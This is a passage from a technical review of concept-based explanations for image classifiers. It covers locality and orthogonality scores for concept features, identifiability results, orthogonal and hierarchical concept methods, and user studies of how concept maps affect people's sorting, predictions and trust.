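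The C²-score replaces only the consistency half of the entropy score. A feature that alternates between beak and tail would score poorly. If the cosine similarity were 0.9 for the same part and 0.1 for different parts, the feature's consistency over many images would be about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a feature that stayed on one part. But a feature that covers the whole bird in every photograph could score well, because its description would hardly change. This is a drawback when evaluating the SRAE, which explains one species at a time and has to separate parts of the same bird.

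The score also depends on whether DINOv2 groups things as people do. Li doubted in 2021 that distances between a network's features could show whether a concept stands for one thing in human terms, because networks tend to mix several visual properties. The correlations with people's ratings suggest that this mixing is a smaller obstacle than Li feared, at least for late layers.

### Building locality into the model

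Researchers can try to build locality into a concept bottleneck model instead of measuring it afterwards. The model scores named concepts, such as "curved beak", and predicts the class from those scores. Because the concepts have names, researchers can test whether each one is in the right part of the image as well as whether it is compact.

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces a map for each concept as part of its own calculation. A 1-by-1 convolution turns the image features at each position into concept values, and the model then combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to give the concept scores. The loss includes an entropy term which, as the formula is written, is taken over the concepts at each position, so it encourages each position to belong to few concepts. The score of Qi and colleagues instead measures whether each concept occupies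 few positions, which this term does not encourage.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with outlines for 18 attributes. They used two measures of overlap between a concept's map and its outline:

IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either the map or the outline

compact IoU = area of overlap / area of the map

If an outline covers 100 pixels and a map covers 40, of which 30 are inside the outline, the IoU is 30 / 110, or 27%, and the compact IoU is 30 / 40, or 75%. Compact IoU favours small maps, since a single-pixel map inside the outline would score 100%.

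SL-CBM had a compact IoU of 44.6%, compared with 39.3% for the best competing model, but its ordinary IoU was slightly lower, at 16.2% compared with 17.1%. Its maps were more precise but did not cover the concepts better. The comparison also favours SL-CBM because the other models produce no maps of their own, so Zhang and colleagues drew theirs with Grad-CAM. Some of the difference may therefore come from Grad-CAM rather than from the image regions the models use. When the weight on the entropy term was too high, the maps became so sparse that the model learned poorly.

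### Local evidence in the wrong place

A stricter way to enforce locality is to limit how much of the image each concept can draw on. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) does this for the CUB birds with BagNet-33, a network in which every feature depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. A concept's score is its highest value over all the patches, so the patch responsible is known exactly without a heat-map method.

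Saralajew and colleagues trained the model with two kinds of labels. Class-level labels, which most work on CUB uses, give every photograph of a species the same 112 concepts. Per-image labels record what an annotator saw in each photograph. The table shows how often the responsible patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct part, in images 224 pixels wide. For eyes, wings and legs, they measured the distance to the nearer visible one of the pair, which avoids the left-right problem in the entropy score.

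| Part the concept refers to | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good indicator of species, and all photographs of a species have the same labels, so the model can predict every concept from a patch of the head. Per-image labels reduced this bias because they vary within a species, but the model still rarely found the tail or legs. The test included only concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, so these errors occurred despite correct predictions.

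Blurring parts of the image confirmed the pattern. In the model with class-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135. The concept embedding model, a widely used design without local patches, responded even less. When the relevant part was blurred, its scores fell by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

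An entropy score would not have revealed this problem, because a "wing colour" concept that always responds to the head is both local and consistent. The SRAE's features have no names, so they can't be in the wrong place in the same sense. If the classifier recognises a species mainly by its head, a faithful feature should fall there. But CUB's part labels are concentrated on the head, so such a feature would get a worse entropy score than an equally compact one on the tail.

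Smaller patches did not solve the problem. Concept accuracy with class-level labels fell from 95.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 90.4% with patches 33 pixels wide, 84.0% with 17 and 76.2% with 9. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the decline to shapes, patterns and colour combinations that don't fit in a small patch. But some of the lost accuracy may not have reflected real concept recognition. Class-level labels agree with what annotators saw in only about 82% of cases, so a model can reach 95.8% only by predicting concepts typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

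## Measuring the independence of concepts

The locality score measures each concept feature separately, so five copies of one compact feature would all score well. Qi and colleagues therefore also measure how much the heat maps of different features overlap.

### Two scores for overlapping maps

They treat each heat map as a list of pixel values and calculate the correlation between every pair of features over the whole dataset. The correlations fill a table P, which has a row and a column for each of the n features and 1s on its diagonal. If the maps were all uncorrelated, every other entry would be 0. Two scores measure how far P is from that ideal:

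norm score = ‖P‖ − √n

determinant score = −ln(det P)

‖P‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both scores are 0 for uncorrelated maps and rise as the maps become more alike.

If the maps of two features have a correlation of 0.5, the squared entries of their correlation matrix add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so the norm score is √2.5 − √2, or 0.167. The determinant is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the determinant score is −ln 0.75, or 0.288.

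The norm score depends only on the size of the correlations between pairs of maps. The determinant score also rises when several maps together reproduce another one. Suppose two maps are uncorrelated and equally variable, and a third is their sum. The third has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others, which gives a moderate norm score of 0.50. But because the third map adds nothing new, the determinant is 0 and the determinant score is infinite.

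### Results for birds and rooms

The table gives the average scores, along with the typical (root-mean-square) correlation that each norm score implies.

| Method | Norm score, birds | Typical correlation, birds | Determinant score, birds | Norm score, rooms | Typical correlation, rooms | Determinant score, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.655 | 0.41 | 2.43 | 0.225 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
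| Classic autoencoder | 0.630 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 0.274 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 0.879 | 0.49 | 3.51 | 0.458 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| Plain network | 0.977 | 0.52 | 4.91 | 0.347 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Lasso | 1.205 | 0.38 | 3.99 | 0.473 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

For the SRAE's five bird features, (√5 + 0.655)² is 8.36. The diagonal contributes 5, leaving 3.36 for the 20 off-diagonal entries. Their mean square is 0.168, so their root mean square is 0.41.

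A correlation of 0.41 is far from orthogonal. Two maps that each covered a tenth of the image evenly would have to share almost half their area to be that correlated. For the rooms, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to sharing a little under a third. The lower correlation may be due to the photographs as much as the method, since furniture is spread around a room while a bird's parts are close together. Qi and colleagues list the remaining correlation as a limitation of their work.

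The SRAE still separates its features better than the plain network. The classic autoencoder does slightly better than the SRAE for birds, which Qi and colleagues consider natural because the classic autoencoder's features don't have to predict the logit. For the rooms, the SRAE has the best scores.

The determinant scores suggest that the overlap is uneven. If every pair of bird features had a correlation of 0.41, the SRAE's determinant score would be 1.14, less than half the reported 2.43. Some features must therefore be much easier to predict from the others, at least for some species. The average over 200 species doesn't show whether this is common or whether a few species with near-duplicate features raise the score.

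Lasso's scores for birds are not comparable with the others because both scores grow with the number of features. With every correlation at 0.5, the norm score is 0.17 for two features, 0.93 for five and 1.86 for eight. Lasso kept about eight units per species, so its norm score of 1.205 implies a typical correlation of about 0.38, slightly lower than the SRAE's. Qi and colleagues count the bird results as a significant improvement over Lasso, but the norm score doesn't support this after adjusting for the number of features. For the rooms, Lasso kept about five units, and the SRAE's maps overlap less than Lasso's.

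### Training and scoring compare different things

The pull-away term in the SRAE's loss penalises features whose values are similar across images, whereas the two scores compare the features' heat maps across pixels. A pair of features can therefore do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

Suppose one feature responds to red foreheads and another to black ones. On a red-headed bird their values are 3 and 0.1, and on a black-headed bird they are 0.1 and 3. The cosine between the two features' values is 0.07, so the pull-away penalty is almost zero. But both features' maps mark the forehead in both images, and scaling each map separately makes the weak feature's map as bright as the strong one's. The correlation between the maps is therefore close to 1. Scores based on this correlation treat the features as duplicates, although a person would call them different concepts, because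 a heat map shows where a feature responds, not the colour or texture it responds to.

The pull-away penalty can be at its maximum even when two features' maps don't overlap at all. For example, a beak feature and a tail feature might both equal 3 on every goldfinch and 0 on every other bird. Because their values are identical, training can lower the penalty only by changing how at least one of them responds, although nothing is wrong with either.

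Qi and colleagues don't report a run in which they removed only the pull-away term, so it is unclear how much that term contributes to the SRAE's better scores.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Two features are orthogonal if the products of their values sum to zero over all the images. They are uncorrelated if this holds after subtracting each feature's average. They are statistically independent if knowing one feature's value gives no information about the other's. None of these properties guarantees that each feature represents only one thing, which a reader needs in order to name it.

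Orthogonal features can be perfectly correlated. If one feature has the values (1, 1, 0, 0) over four images and another has (0, 0, 1, 1), their dot product is zero, but their correlation is −1 because one is on exactly when the other is off. Conversely, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are statistically independent but have a cosine of 0.5. For non-negative features, the pull-away term therefore favours features that are never active on the same image over features that are independent.

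Two features can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the second feature be x². The average of x is 0, and so is the average of x × x², so the correlation is 0. A correlation matrix does not show this dependence because it measures only how well a straight line relates two features.

Even full independence doesn't ensure that a feature describes only one thing. If head size and wing length varied independently and followed bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference would also be independent of each other, though each would combine head size with wing length.

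### One feature for two concepts

Li uses six images of one class to illustrate the "A or B" problem, in which one feature represents two concepts. Images 1 to 3 show only concept A, and images 4 to 6 show only concept B.

Suppose the logit is 40 for all six images. Two features with values (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), each with a weight of 40, are orthogonal and predict the logit perfectly. A single feature that stands for "A or B" has the value 1 for every image and, with a weight of 40, also predicts the logit perfectly. It satisfies orthogonality too, because there is no second feature for it to duplicate.

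Only the reconstruction term can favour separate features for A and B, because they help the decoder rebuild units that respond differently to the two. But the SRAE can leave those units unreconstructed, and merging A and B frees one of its five features to rebuild other units. Li attributes the merging to this kind of parsimony.

For the downy woodpecker, the merged feature marked the red spot on males and stripes on the head and body of females. A second feature marked the body stripes in both sexes, so the two maps were separate for males but partly overlapped for females. Qi and colleagues suggest that the most informative cue appears only in males, so training added other cues to the same feature. They note that orthogonality and locality are both worse for females. Averaging over all the photographs would partly hide this difference between the sexes.

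Li argues that a better loss would have to reward purity, meaning that each feature explains a single concept that people would recognize. Purity is hard to measure automatically without labels for subgroups such as males and females.

People can judge whether features represent separate concepts by grouping their heat maps, as in the naming study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues. If one feature's maps fall into two groups, the feature probably combines two concepts. If two features' maps fall into the same group, the features are probably duplicates.

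### When the true concepts can be recovered

The merging problem raises the question of when any method is guaranteed to find the right concepts without labels. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study this for images generated from a known number of components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length. They assume that a network's layer contains a linear mixture of these components. A method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to recover each one separately, though not necessarily in the original order or at the original scale.

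They compare four conditions that make this possible:

- Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for uncorrelated directions at right angles, works if the components are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie along orthogonal directions in the layer.
- Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, works if the components are independent and at most one follows a bell curve. The bell-curve exception is the problem with the head and wing example.
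- Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) works if small changes in different components affect different pixels.
- Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires only that the changes be orthogonal. For example, a component that brightens two pixels equally and another that brightens one and darkens the other affect the same pixels, but their effects, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal.

DMA and IMA allow the components to depend on each other in any way, because they rely on how a component changes the image, not on how often it occurs with others. IMA also requires the relative strengths of the effects to differ between at least two images. Otherwise it could not determine whether a uniform sky consists of left and right halves or upper and lower halves.

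Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes with six known components, after making pairs of components correlated. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each discovered concept predicts exactly one true component and vice versa. In one test, they correlated the floor and background colours and applied the methods to a β-VAE, a generative network designed to separate components. The network's own features scored 0.50, compared with 0.26 for PCA, 0.57 for ICA, 0.62 for IMA and 0.64 for DMA. Across four such networks and three pairs of correlated components, DMA scored highest in 11 of 12 cases.

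For an ordinary classifier, the best method depended on the correlation. Without correlations, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA scored 0.37. With a fairly strong correlation, ICA fell to 0.31 and DMA scored 0.39. With scores this low, even the best method was far from recovering the components. Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a ResNet-50 trained on the CUB birds, where one of the concepts it found ranged from white birds to black ones. These photographs have no true components, so the researchers could only compare the concepts with human labels. They acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy the conditions exactly.

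DMA's training objective compares the absolute gradients of different concepts at each pixel, which is similar to comparing heat maps. The SRAE's map scores therefore resemble a criterion that can identify concepts. Its pull-away term compares values across images and does not resemble such a criterion.

But the guarantee doesn't carry over to the SRAE. Its encoder is nonlinear, and the proof also requires as many discovered concepts as components. With that many concepts, if one merged A and B, another would have to contain part of A or B too, and their gradients would overlap. With only five features for a layer with many more components, one feature can merge A and B while the other four avoid both. The maps would then be perfectly separate, and the merging would go undetected.

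In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove a related result for generative models. Under some technical conditions, dependent components can be recovered if their effects on the image are orthogonal and every combination of their values can occur. Their example is the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by its horizontal and vertical positions or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have orthogonal effects. On a rectangular field, however, every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, while the largest distances occur only at angles towards the corners. Only the horizontal and vertical positions therefore meet the condition that every combination can occur.

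Simon and colleagues also tested whether pressure towards statistical independence is enough to separate the components. A β-VAE has such pressure, but its design also pushes the effects of its features towards orthogonality. They replaced the part responsible for orthogonality and kept the pressure towards independence. The average score for separating the components fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one set of artificial scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another.

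The condition on combinations helps explain why Li's six-image case is hard. Those images show A without B and B without A, but never both, so this result does not guarantee that a method can separate A from B, even if they affect different pixels.

### Concepts that occur together

Real concepts often occur together, so forcing them to be independent may distort them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* using concept activation vectors. Each vector is a direction in a network layer's activation space that points from images without a labelled concept towards images with it. In CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, so their vectors point in similar directions.

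To separate them, Erogullari and colleagues train all the vectors together:

loss = error in fitting the concept labels + α × sum of squared differences between the table of cosines and the ideal table

The ideal table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. They also define a concept's orthogonality as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and the others. If a "beard" vector has cosines of 0.6 with "necktie" and −0.2 with "makeup", its orthogonality is 1 − (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

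With a VGG16 and 40 labelled attributes, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal and slightly improved how well they separated images with and without each concept. Much larger values made this separation much worse, because the vectors became orthogonal without pointing towards their concepts. There were also differences between concepts that were not visible in the averages. For example, fine-tuning existing vectors in this way improved the one for "pale skin" but made the one for "young" worse.

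Orthogonal vectors were useful for changing one concept at a time. When the researchers used a generative model to add a necktie to a face, the original vector also added a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal one added only the tie. In another test, they put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier only slightly more robust to timestamps and much less accurate on clean pictures. When they removed the orthogonal vector instead, the classifier did well on both kinds of picture.

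These results show that orthogonal vectors are better for editing, but an explanation should reflect the classifier's reasoning. Before the change, the heat map for "blond hair" gave negative credit to the necktie, and afterwards this credit largely disappeared. If the classifier does treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair, the cleaner map leaves out part of its reasoning. To decide which map is more faithful, researchers would have to test the classifier, for example by removing the tie from the picture.

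*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for orthogonal directions in models that recognise concepts correctly in new combinations. Suppose a model detects a hat with a weighted sum of its activations. If adding glasses must not change that sum, the change in activations that glasses cause has to be orthogonal to the hat detector's weights. This argument concerns the directions that represent concepts and does not limit how often hats and glasses appear together.

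Pairwise scores can miss some overlap between concepts that occupy more than one direction. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) gives the example of gender, which has two classes in the data, and profession, which has 28. The part of the model that represents gender has only one dimension, too few to reveal a person's profession, so gender appears separate from profession. But the part that represents profession overlaps with the gender direction. Researchers therefore have to test whether each concept is separate from the other. A correlation between two single numbers can't show this difference because it is symmetric.

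### Orthogonal subspaces

A concept can also be represented by a subspace, a group of directions in a layer. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divide a layer into subspaces at right angles to one another. They rotate the activations into these subspaces and then back again, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The contribution of one subspace is

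relevance = (activations in the subspace) · (model response in the subspace)

The model response is the relevance that a method such as LRP assigns to each activation, divided by that activation. Suppose a layer has activations (2, 1) and the model response is (3, 4), so the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Along the direction (1, 1) / √2, the activations and the response are 3 / √2 and 7 / √2, which gives a relevance of 10.5. Along (1, −1) / √2, they are 1 / √2 and −1 / √2, which gives a relevance of −0.5. The two relevances still add up to 10.

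The total stays the same for any set of orthogonal directions that spans the layer, so orthogonality alone cannot show which directions are concepts. Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to choose them:

- Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. Ordinary PCA can instead choose a direction in which the activations vary widely but which the classifier ignores.
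- Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) finds several subspaces at once. Its objective favours subspaces that are very relevant in some images and discourages solutions in which one subspace has most of the relevance. For the class "basketball", it separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

They evaluated both methods with a deletion test on image patches, where lower scores are better. For one VGG16 with LRP, a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. It even outperformed the ordinary heat map, which scored 5.97. They suggest that the full set of activations includes negative signals that hide some relevant features.

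The evaluation of DRSA removed the top patches from four maps in parallel, which lowers the score most when the maps mark different evidence. DRSA scored 2.81, subspaces built from units labelled by Network Dissection scored 3.36, and random subspaces scored 4.07. Random subspaces achieve about 60% of DRSA's improvement over a single map, and the rest depends on choosing the subspaces well.

Orthogonal subspaces handle concepts that occur together better than the pull-away term does. For example, if two concepts have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) in three images, their axes are orthogonal even though their activations rise together. DRSA can therefore separate concepts whose activations are correlated. Its concept contributions also add up to the classifier's logit, to the extent that the underlying attribution method preserves the total, whereas an SRAE has to learn to predict the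 logit. But each of the four subspaces has a quarter of the layer's dimensions, so a "concept" can still contain many different patterns.

### Orthogonality between levels

Concepts can also be nested. A red forehead is part of a head, so the heat map of a "forehead" feature should lie inside that of a "head" feature. If the head covers 10% of the image and the forehead a quarter of the head, the two maps have a correlation of 0.48. The map scores would penalise this overlap even though both features are accurate.

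*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) uses a weaker requirement for such cases, called conditional orthogonality. The directions of two concepts must be orthogonal if the concepts are at different levels of a hierarchy, but may overlap if they are at the same level. For example, "bird" could have the direction (1, 0, 0), "goldfinch" (0, 1, 0) and "canary" (0, 0.8, 0.6). The directions for both species are orthogonal to the one for "bird", but their cosine similarity to each other is 0.8 because the two birds look alike.

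Costa and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder, MP-SAE, that suits this structure. It finds the concept that best matches the activations, subtracts that concept's contribution and repeats this on what remains. For example, if the activations are (3, 2, 0), which is 3 of "bird" plus 2 of "goldfinch", then "bird", "goldfinch" and "canary" initially match by 3, 2 and 1.6. The method chooses "bird" and subtracts it, leaving (0, 2, 0). It then chooses "goldfinch", and nothing remains. A method that used all three initial matches at once would also report 1.6 of "canary", which isn't in the image.

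They tested this on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Two standard sparse autoencoders mixed the children's directions with their parents'. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relationships between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless the siblings were very similar, in which case it also made errors.

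On pretrained image models, the concepts in MP-SAE's full dictionary overlapped more than those in standard sparse autoencoders, but the concepts it used together for any one input overlapped less. An independence score over the whole dictionary would therefore rank MP-SAE lower, although a reader of a single explanation would see more distinct concepts. Costa and colleagues caution that the method assumes a hierarchy and may not suit concepts without one. MP-SAE also chooses concepts one at a time, so an early mistake can affect every later choice.

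## Testing the explanations on people

A concept feature can score well on faithfulness, locality and orthogonality but still mean nothing to a person looking at its heat map. Qi and colleagues therefore tested whether concept maps help people distinguish images that non-experts find hard to tell apart.

### Sorting gulls and cancer cells

The study used images of four species of gull from the CUB dataset (California, herring, slaty-backed and western) and microscope images of four types of breast cancer cell. Thirty participants sorted unlabelled images, ten at a time, into groups. Most participants were under 31 and had never taken a course in artificial intelligence.

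Each participant sorted one batch of gulls and one batch of cells under each of three conditions:

- **No map.** Participants saw only the images.
- **Single map.** Each image came with one Excitation Backprop heat map of the network's output.
- **Concept maps.** Each image came with seven heat maps, one for each concept feature, and a number above each map gave that feature's contribution to the prediction.

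The order of the two map conditions was random. In a later study, 14 other people sorted images first without maps and then with a single map from DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT was the method that stayed sensitive to the network's later layers in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

The score was purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. If a group contains three images that the network classifies as western gulls and one as a herring gull, three of the four count. Qi and colleagues used the network's predictions rather than the true classes, so participants also got credit for reproducing the network's mistakes.

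| Images | No map | Single map (Excitation Backprop) | Single map (DeepLIFT) | Concept maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulls | 56% | 62% | 57.8% | 72% |
| Cells | 75% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 79% |

Participants did better with concept maps than with single maps on both gulls and cells, and both differences were statistically significant. For the cells, however, concept maps did not significantly improve on having no map, and participants did slightly worse with single maps than with none. One participant said that outgrowths made some cells obvious. Li later wrote that after a brief learning period people sorted the cells almost as well as the network, which left little room for explanations to help.

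Li describes the improvement on gulls as 28%, which is roughly the relative increase from 56% to 72%. The absolute increase is 16 percentage points.

### Limits of the sorting test

Small batches make purity look high even when people guess. Suppose a batch of ten images contains three from each of two classes and two from each of two others, and someone splits it at random into groups of three, three, two and two. On average, the most common class accounts for 1.52 images in a group of three and 1.18 in a group of two. The expected purity is (2 × 1.52 + 2 × 1.18) / 10, or 54%.

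Participants without maps sorted the gulls barely better than chance, scoring about 4 on a scale where random sorting is 0 and perfect sorting is 100. The score rose to 17 or 8 with a single map, depending on the method, and to 39 with concept maps. The concept maps clearly helped, but participants were still far from reproducing the network's groups. Purity rises with the number of groups (ten groups of one image each would score 100%), so these comparisons are fair only if participants made similar numbers of groups in every condition.

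Practice may account for some of the gain over having no map, because everyone seems to have done the no-map condition first. It can't explain the advantage over Excitation Backprop's single maps, since the order of those two conditions was random. The DeepLIFT comparison is weaker because it involved different people.

More seriously, the numbers above the concept maps could have helped people sort the images without recognising any concept. If the third feature made the largest contribution to every western gull and the fifth to every herring gull, a participant could group the images by those numbers and ignore the maps. Participants who saw single maps could not do this. A fourth condition, with the seven numbers but no maps, would show how much of the improvement came from the maps.

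The study used explanation networks that cover four classes at once, not the single-class ones that Qi and colleagues scored for faithfulness, locality and orthogonality. This makes it easier to compare gulls, but the low error of 0.166 does not apply to these networks. The test also covered only four of the 200 bird species. Li acknowledges that small selections like this can raise suspicions of cherry-picking and recommends increasingly large studies, as in drug trials, with the failures published too.

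Even a perfect sorting score would not show that someone understands the network. Suppose the network recognises western gulls by their dark backs and a participant recognises them by their bills. Their labels could match on every image even though the participant is wrong about how the network classifies the gulls. Li notes that people learn visual categories quickly, so they can match a good network's accuracy without help from the explanation.

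Li suggests asking people to predict the outputs of several networks, some more accurate than others. Someone who has only learned to recognise gulls would predict that every network answers correctly. To do well, a participant would have to notice from the explanations which networks make mistakes and when.

### Predicting the network's answers

Shitole and colleagues tested explanations of a single VGG network on people. They showed participants a photograph and two copies with different parts hidden, and asked which copy the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Participants answered ten questions, each first without an explanation and then with one. Guessing would give five correct answers on average.

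Sixty students were randomly assigned to three groups, each of which used one kind of explanation. Two groups saw heat maps, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with I-GOS. The third saw structured attention graphs, which start from up to three image regions that a beam search found sufficient for a confident classification. Below each region, the graph shows what remains after removing one patch, along with the network's new confidence. A viewer might see, for example, that confidence stays high without part of the wing but not without the beak.

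Participants got 8.6 answers out of ten right on average with the graphs, compared with 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Li reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while the single heat maps lowered it slightly but not significantly. Li suggests that a single map may mislead people by drawing their attention to only one of several sufficient regions.

The task suited the graphs well because they display the network's confidence in partly hidden images, and the questions were about other partly hidden versions of the same photograph. A participant could find the most similar image in the graph and read off its confidence. The result shows that people can use this information to predict new cases, but not that they could predict the network's output for a different photograph. Concept maps would need the same test before anyone could compare them with the graphs.

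The graphs' presentation also affected accuracy and speed. With an earlier version, participants' accuracy was only 66%, although they spent 140% more time than they did without an explanation. They spent much of that time matching the images in the question with those in the graph. The researchers then added a feature that highlights the relevant parts of the graph when a participant clicks on an answer. Accuracy rose to 86% and response times fell by 30%, though participants still took about 70% longer than with ordinary heat maps.

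Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more people to test two reduced versions of the graphs, one without the highlighting and one with the highlighting but only the starting regions. Both groups scored significantly lower than the people who used the full version. An explanation can therefore contain the right information and still fail because people can't find it.

### Naming and rating concepts

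In their naming study, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues tested more directly whether people can say what a concept is, which neither sorting nor prediction requires. The five annotators who grouped the heat maps could see which species each map came from but not which feature, so their groups are an independent check on whether each feature stands for one thing.

The check measures purity with two scores. The first is the share of maps in a named group that come from the group's most common feature. The second is the share of a feature's named maps that received the feature's most common name. Averaged over the annotators, the first score ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across the species, and the second ranged from 0.37 for the common tern to 0.77.

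People therefore often split one feature's maps into several concepts. This could be because features merge different cues, as with the downy woodpecker, or because the heat maps contain errors. In either case, a single name such as "red forehead" can be misleading about what a feature does across a whole species.

The annotators grouped the maps fairly consistently. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched the groups of two annotators one to one, the matched groups shared 78% of the maps that both people had named. The figure rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's, as when one annotator wrote "wing" and another separated open wings from the rest of the body. Most annotators, though, named every important map for fewer than half of the images.

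Names can also usefully summarise how a network classifies a species. In one annotator's summary, the eye was the only named concept for 88% of the black-capped vireos. Someone who knows that many birds have similar eyes might ask whether the network can reliably recognise this species.

*FaCT* asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts rather than name them. They looked at the ten images that most strongly activated a concept and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. They rated 200 concepts from an early and a late layer of DenseNet-121, along with 60 of the network's ordinary channels. The FaCT concepts scored much higher than the channels at both layers.

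In a control condition, participants saw the same ten images without heat maps. Nobody rated both versions of the same concept. Adding the maps raised the ratings of early concepts by about 0.5 points, and a few gained much more. A concept for upward curves, for example, gained 2.5 points, probably because people could not tell from whole photographs that the curves were the common feature.

The average gain may be too high, because the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. With about four people rating each version, some concepts will get a low score by chance. A concept that most people would rate 3 might get 2.25 from one group and 3 from the next, even if the maps made no difference. Including all the concepts would remove this bias. Also, a high rating shows only that people think they see a pattern. To check whether they see the right one, researchers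 could ask them to pick out new images that activate the concept.

### Trust and performance

People's confidence is a poor guide to how much an explanation helps them. In the gull study, participants were more confident with either kind of map than with none, and their confidence did not differ noticeably between the two kinds. Yet they scored 72% with concept maps and 62% with single maps. When asked directly, they significantly preferred the concept maps.

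Li reports the same problem in several of the group's studies, where simple heat maps raised people's trust but did not improve their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made them worse. Participants who used structured attention graphs were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while those who used single heat maps were about equally confident in both.

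People can also be too forgiving when a concept explanation reveals a flaw. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each judgment, it displayed five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five have the same background as the original, the system may be relying on the background, which doesn't show whether anyone is in danger.

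Participants noticed when relevant features varied. On a 100-point scale, they rated the system 60.1 on average when the images preserved the person's distance from the tracks and 48.5 when they did not. But the averages for matching and varied backgrounds, 55.0 and 53.6, did not differ significantly. Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones and 40 showed no clear preference. An instruction video had warned all of them that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on other images.

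In an earlier experiment with 33 people, described in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) found that participants rated concepts that sensibly covered several actions no higher than concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. Both experiments used hand-picked images and measured ratings, so they don't show whether people would make worse decisions with a real system. But they suggest that people may judge a concept by how closely its examples resemble the image, even when a broader concept would work better.

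Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard maps that fall on the background as possible warnings about the classifier. However, people might find it reassuring when a feature in an explanation network consistently marks the branch under a goldfinch.

In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them in writing, but the accuracy of their decisions did not meaningfully change. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

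Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people follow it on 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. People are right when they follow a correct answer or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. If explanations raise the rates at which people follow correct and wrong answers to 85% and 60%, people follow the AI on 80% of all questions instead of 72%, but their accuracy is still 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%.

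Concept maps could have the same effect, and a sorting score would not reveal it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring whether people recover from an AI's errors, as well as their confidence and trust. Its first study shows the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to distinguish their effects. In a similar test of an explanation network, participants would identify a gull after seeing the network's answer and again after seeing the concept maps. Researchers would then compare how often the maps led people to correct the network's mistakes with how often they led people to reject its correct answers.
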